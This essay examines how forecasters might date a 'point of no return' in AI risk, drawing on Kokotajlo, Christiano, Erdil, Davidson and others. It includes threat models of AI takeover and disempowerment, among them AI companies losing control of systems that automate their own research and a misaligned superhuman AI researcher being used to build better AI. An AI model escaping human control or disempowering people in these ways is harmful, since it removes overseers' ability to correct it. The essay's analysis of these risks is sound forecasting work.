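Cotra has suggested a measure that should respond sooner than GDP. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026), she imagines AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. This measure would reflect new discoveries before anyone had built the factories to use them. It would still miss a point of no return that happened inside an AI company before its systems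 had been used for anything else.

### Could dangerous AI arrive before growth responds?

The gap between AI's abilities and economic growth in 2026 is good evidence that GDP lags behind AI, but not that a point of no return has passed or will come before a boom. Whether either is true also depends on when AI able to cause a point of no return arrives, which we can't tell from growth figures. We would expect growth of 2% if both events were still far off, but growth might also be 2% if a point of no return had passed a month ago. If growth instead reached 9% while people working on AI risk still had most of their influence, Kokotajlo's claim that the point of no return will probably come first would prove wrong.

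There are only forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation of METR's results implies superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year.

Christiano gave a probability for something similar in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking as a private citizen. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He said the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in the same period was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

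His main short-term worry is that AI companies are automating their own research. This could quickly increase the amount and quality of AI research, and the companies could lose control of their systems partway through. They might also find it very hard to stop, because somebody could steal the AI or the methods for building it, and a company that paused might soon face a rival with the same technology. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until their security is better. He said they should "stop that right now" (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

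Most of this could happen inside a few companies' data centres, much like Kokotajlo's example of a developer with an unreleased superhuman system. If superintelligence arrived within a year and soon afterwards caused world output to double in one year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first, so takeoff would be fast by Christiano's 2018 test.

These estimates don't show that Christiano has given up his view that growth will speed up before the point of no return. One in three is less than even odds, so he could still expect growth to come first in most of the remaining cases. Superintelligence might also arrive without any loss of control.

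Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in November 2026, is more doubtful about a sudden jump. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI improves very rapidly and becomes more capable than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

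Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. If progress follows Erdil's median, companies will be able to adopt new generations of AI as they appear over more than a decade. Economic growth would then be much more likely to speed up before the point of no return.

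## Can anyone put a date on a point of no return?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about when AI will surpass human experts, but they mean roughly the same event. To date a point of no return, a forecaster first has to say whose influence they mean and how much of it must be lost.

LessWrong, the forum where Kokotajlo published his 2020 posts, reviews old posts every year. A reviewer of his October post accepted its practical advice that people have to act before an outcome happens. But the reviewer objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world, arguing that it exists only relative to the interventions somebody could use.

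The reviewer's example was a net under a falling ball. Without air resistance, a 1 kg ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb 49 kg·m/s can stop it during the first 5 seconds, and one that can absorb 98 kg·m/s can stop it during the first 10. A ball dropped from 600 metres lands after about 11 seconds if no net catches it, but the last moment for stopping it depends on the net. It would therefore make no sense to use that moment to decide how strong a net to buy.

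Historians could similarly record the date of an AI takeover, but the date of the point of no return would depend on what people could have tried. Another participant argued that if anything physically possible counts as an option, there is almost no point of no return, because somebody could always type the code for a safe AI. Nobody knows what to type, so a useful definition has to count only what people could realistically do.

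Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this. He pointed out that his post already made the point of no return relative to a "we", which could be a group or a single person with some influence now. The reviewer still argued that gradual loss of influence was the underlying reality and any date only approximated it. Kokotajlo's post mentioned gradual loss, but only in a short paragraph near the end. The reviewer expected influence to be too complicated for anyone to point to the moment when everything went wrong, and said that such a moment, if it existed, would be surprising and need explaining.

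The reviewer added that a pessimist with short timelines should think most of the loss of influence has already happened. In the reviewer's account, some was lost when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that he measured the loss from present influence, so past losses don't count. For him, the point of no return comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up".

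The other participant defended the date as a simplification that separates the time when people can still prevent something from the time when it happens. In the film *Armageddon*, for example, a nuclear bomb has to go off well before the asteroid reaches Earth. The reviewer replied that, in that case, the post should have called it a simplified model, and Kokotajlo offered to add those words.

The reviewer is right that the date depends on people's options, but it is still worth estimating. The date when someone's savings run out also depends on how they spend, and people usefully estimate that. The practical question is whether different reasonable choices lead to similar dates.

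### An explicit definition

Kokotajlo didn't give a formula, but his replies suggest one. The following is a reconstruction. Let R(t) be the largest reduction in AI risk that a particular group could still achieve by doing its best from time t onwards. Choose a starting date t₀ and a share s. The point of no return is then the first time after t₀ at which

R(t) < s × R(t₀).

If the group's influence halves every two years, it falls to a share s of its starting level after 2 × log₂(1/s) years. The table compares this with a slower decline and with a sudden one. All the rates are invented.

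| How influence falls | Below 50% | Below 25% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 6.6 years |
| Halves every 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 16.6 years |
| Falls 10% a year for 5 years, then halves every month | 5.0 years | 5.1 years | 5.2 years |

When influence falls steadily, the date depends heavily on the threshold. If Kokotajlo's "significantly less influence" means falling below 70%, and losing most of it means falling below 25%, the top row puts the first at about one year and the second at about four. In the bottom row, people who disagree about the threshold would still choose dates within about eleven weeks of each other.

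Whether a point of no return has a fairly clear date depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo's example of an unreleased superhuman system is close to the bottom row, and a sudden jump in AI's abilities would be the kind of explanation the reviewer asked for. If people instead lose influence as AI gradually replaces them in the economy and government, the upper rows are more realistic and a single date is not very informative.

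The first two rows could also describe two groups in the same world. Independent researchers might lose influence quickly because AI companies stop listening to them, while a government that can order data centres to close might keep most of its influence for years. A date estimated for one group could therefore badly mislead the other.

The date also depends on when someone asks. If a group's influence halves every two years and the threshold is 25% of its influence on the starting date, someone who asks in 2020 gets 2024, and someone who asks in 2026 gets 2030. The answer is always four years away, even though by 2026 the group has only an eighth of the influence it had in 2020. Kokotajlo's rule that past losses don't count suits someone deciding what to do next, because they can use only the influence that remains. But anyone checking an old forecast has to keep its original starting date.

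### Can lost influence come back?

A commenter on the October post pointed out that people's ability to help could grow as well as shrink. Today they are "blind" to the outcomes they are trying to shape, but later they may understand the problem well enough to solve it. A new alignment technique could make R(t) rise even while the time left gets shorter.

Political influence can recover too. Some people distinguish a hard point of no return, when AI can stop humans from turning it off, from a soft one, when humans could still turn it off but governments no longer have the will to. One objection is that political will can return. For example, mass unemployment caused by AI could bring an anti-AI party to power. One answer is that the soft point comes only when AI interests have captured governments so thoroughly that no independent will remains, which is a much stricter condition than a temporary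 lack of interest in regulation.

The formula above doesn't make this distinction, because it uses the first time influence falls below the threshold. If a group's influence drops to 20% for a year and then recovers to 60%, few people would call the drop a point of no return. A better version would require influence to stay below the threshold afterwards. But then nobody could be sure at the time that the point had passed, because influence might still recover.

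In 2020, Kokotajlo called the likely opposition to a misaligned AI a tiny group. People concerned about AI risk have since gained some access to AI companies. METR has worked inside Anthropic, and Christiano sits on OpenAI's board. It is harder to say whether they can reduce the risk more than they could in 2020, because AI has also become much more powerful and companies have much more money at stake.

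### How would forecasters know it had passed?

Two people who forecast a point of no return might watch the same events and disagree about whether it had happened. A growth forecast, such as world output doubling within four years, is easier to check because anyone can look up the figures.

Around the start of 2022, Kokotajlo and a critic disagreed about how powerful AI persuasion would have to be to cause a point of no return. Kokotajlo thought cheaper and more effective propaganda and censorship might be enough, because they would make governments and companies worse at responding to a new problem. The critic thought AI would have to be able to get more than half the population to do whatever its users wanted. The critic added that if public reasoning was already much worse than at its historical peak, somebody could claim the point had passed. Kokotajlo admitted that he didn't yet have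 good metrics for forecasting either persuasion or the point of no return, and said he was working on it.

He has nevertheless given dates. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, from November 2020, he put the chance of a point of no return by 2030 at about 50%. In the later exchange with the critic, he gave about a 20% chance of an AI-induced one within five years, and said he would lower his confidence in short timelines accordingly if it didn't happen. Together, the two figures imply that five years without a point of no return would by itself reduce the chance of one by 2030 from 50% to 0.3/0.8, or about 38%. But Kokotajlo thought other developments in those years would more likely make him expect it sooner.

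Those five years are now almost over. Kokotajlo evidently doesn't think the point has passed, since in November 2026 he and his colleagues were still calling for AI companies to pause. But that is the forecaster's own judgement, and no public statistic can confirm it.

Betting doesn't solve the problem either. Kokotajlo wrote that money was useful to him only before the point of no return, so winnings paid afterwards would be worth almost nothing to him. People who expect AI to take longer could pay him now and collect a larger sum later if he was wrong. He had already made a bet of this kind, but an ordinary loan was cheaper. He could borrow $100 and repay perhaps $130 in 2035, while a bet might require him to repay $1,000. He suggested trading effort instead. Capable people with longer timelines would spend five years acting as if his were right, and he would then act as if theirs were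 right.

Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong thing. That is a good answer here for someone choosing a career, who has to guess how long their work will remain useful even if nobody can check the guess. It is less convincing for published forecasts, because readers learn whom to trust partly by seeing who was right.

### What forecasters date instead

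Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measured takeoff by AI's abilities. He estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could do all of them. If such AI arrived by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance that the transition would take less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten. Like Cotra's definition, this measure avoids the deployment lag.

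Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. If AI's share of tasks rose evenly over a three-year takeoff, it would pass 60% after 1.5 years and 85% after about 2.4 years. On that view, much of the takeoff would be over before AI was capable enough to take control, though people could lose influence earlier for political reasons.

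Davidson also estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would exist before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy, though he warned that this estimate was especially uncertain. That sum is roughly 3% of world output, and AI would have to add about twice as much in the first year alone to raise world growth from 3% to 9%. His chance of dangerous AI arriving before a boom of that size should therefore be at least 15%, and could be well above it.

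Financial markets offer a measure that looks ahead. *AGI and the EMH* argues that long-term interest rates, after inflation, would be high if investors expected advanced AI. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) The argument uses the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth, σ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and ρ is how much they discount the future, partly because they might die. If σ is 1 and investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 10%, the interest rate should rise by eight percentage points. A new 8% yearly chance of death should raise it by about the same amount.

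Rates should therefore respond to both good and bad outcomes, but they can't show which one investors expect. They also have no direct connection to influence, so an investor who expected people to lose control in 2028 and then get rich for twenty years would affect rates in much the same way as one who expected an ordinary boom. Markets are most useful for finding out whether investors expect AI to change the world soon, and investors can be wrong.

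Kokotajlo now mostly helps forecast AI abilities. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, gives forecasts for two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much, and they put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

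METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic was their main reason for the change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had given forecasts for an easier milestone, Automated Coder. This is AI that a leading company would keep for coding if it had to choose between the AI and its human software engineers.

| August 2026 forecast for Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
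|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Within three months, Lifland went from a median forecast of January 2030 for automated coding to thinking that AI would probably automate AI research by the end of 2027, a shift of at least two years. A more precise definition makes a forecast easier to check, but not stable enough to plan a long career around.

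SAR is still closer to the point of no return than GDP is. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies aren't on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build better AI would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also expect China could probably steal the method for training it. This makes SAR a plausible deadline for much of the work they want done.

The deadline for each kind of work depends on how long the work takes. Suppose SAR arrives in December 2027. A treaty that took two years to negotiate would have had to be under way by December 2025, and a five-year doctorate by December 2022. Companies that needed six months to arrange a pause could start as late as June 2027. Dating each option separately requires more guesses than dating one point of no return, but people can check more of those guesses, for example by finding out how long treaties and doctorates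 usually take.

These deadlines would change if people used the influence they still had. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but its authors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That would delay SAR and give other projects more time. SAR is also hard for outsiders to verify, because its definition depends on what a company would prefer to do and much of the evidence is inside the company.

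In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) keeps the point of no return as one of six things to put a date on. The others are AI with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. He defines the point of no return as the time when human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. Because this definition covers all of humanity, its date could be much later than the one for the small group in Kokotajlo's definition.

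Mowshowitz accepts that people will probably lose control gradually, but he still finds "point of no return" a useful term. He thinks humanity could realistically pass that point in 2027, though he considers it unlikely. He advises against any plan that needs more time than that, and against any plan that depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they happen later.
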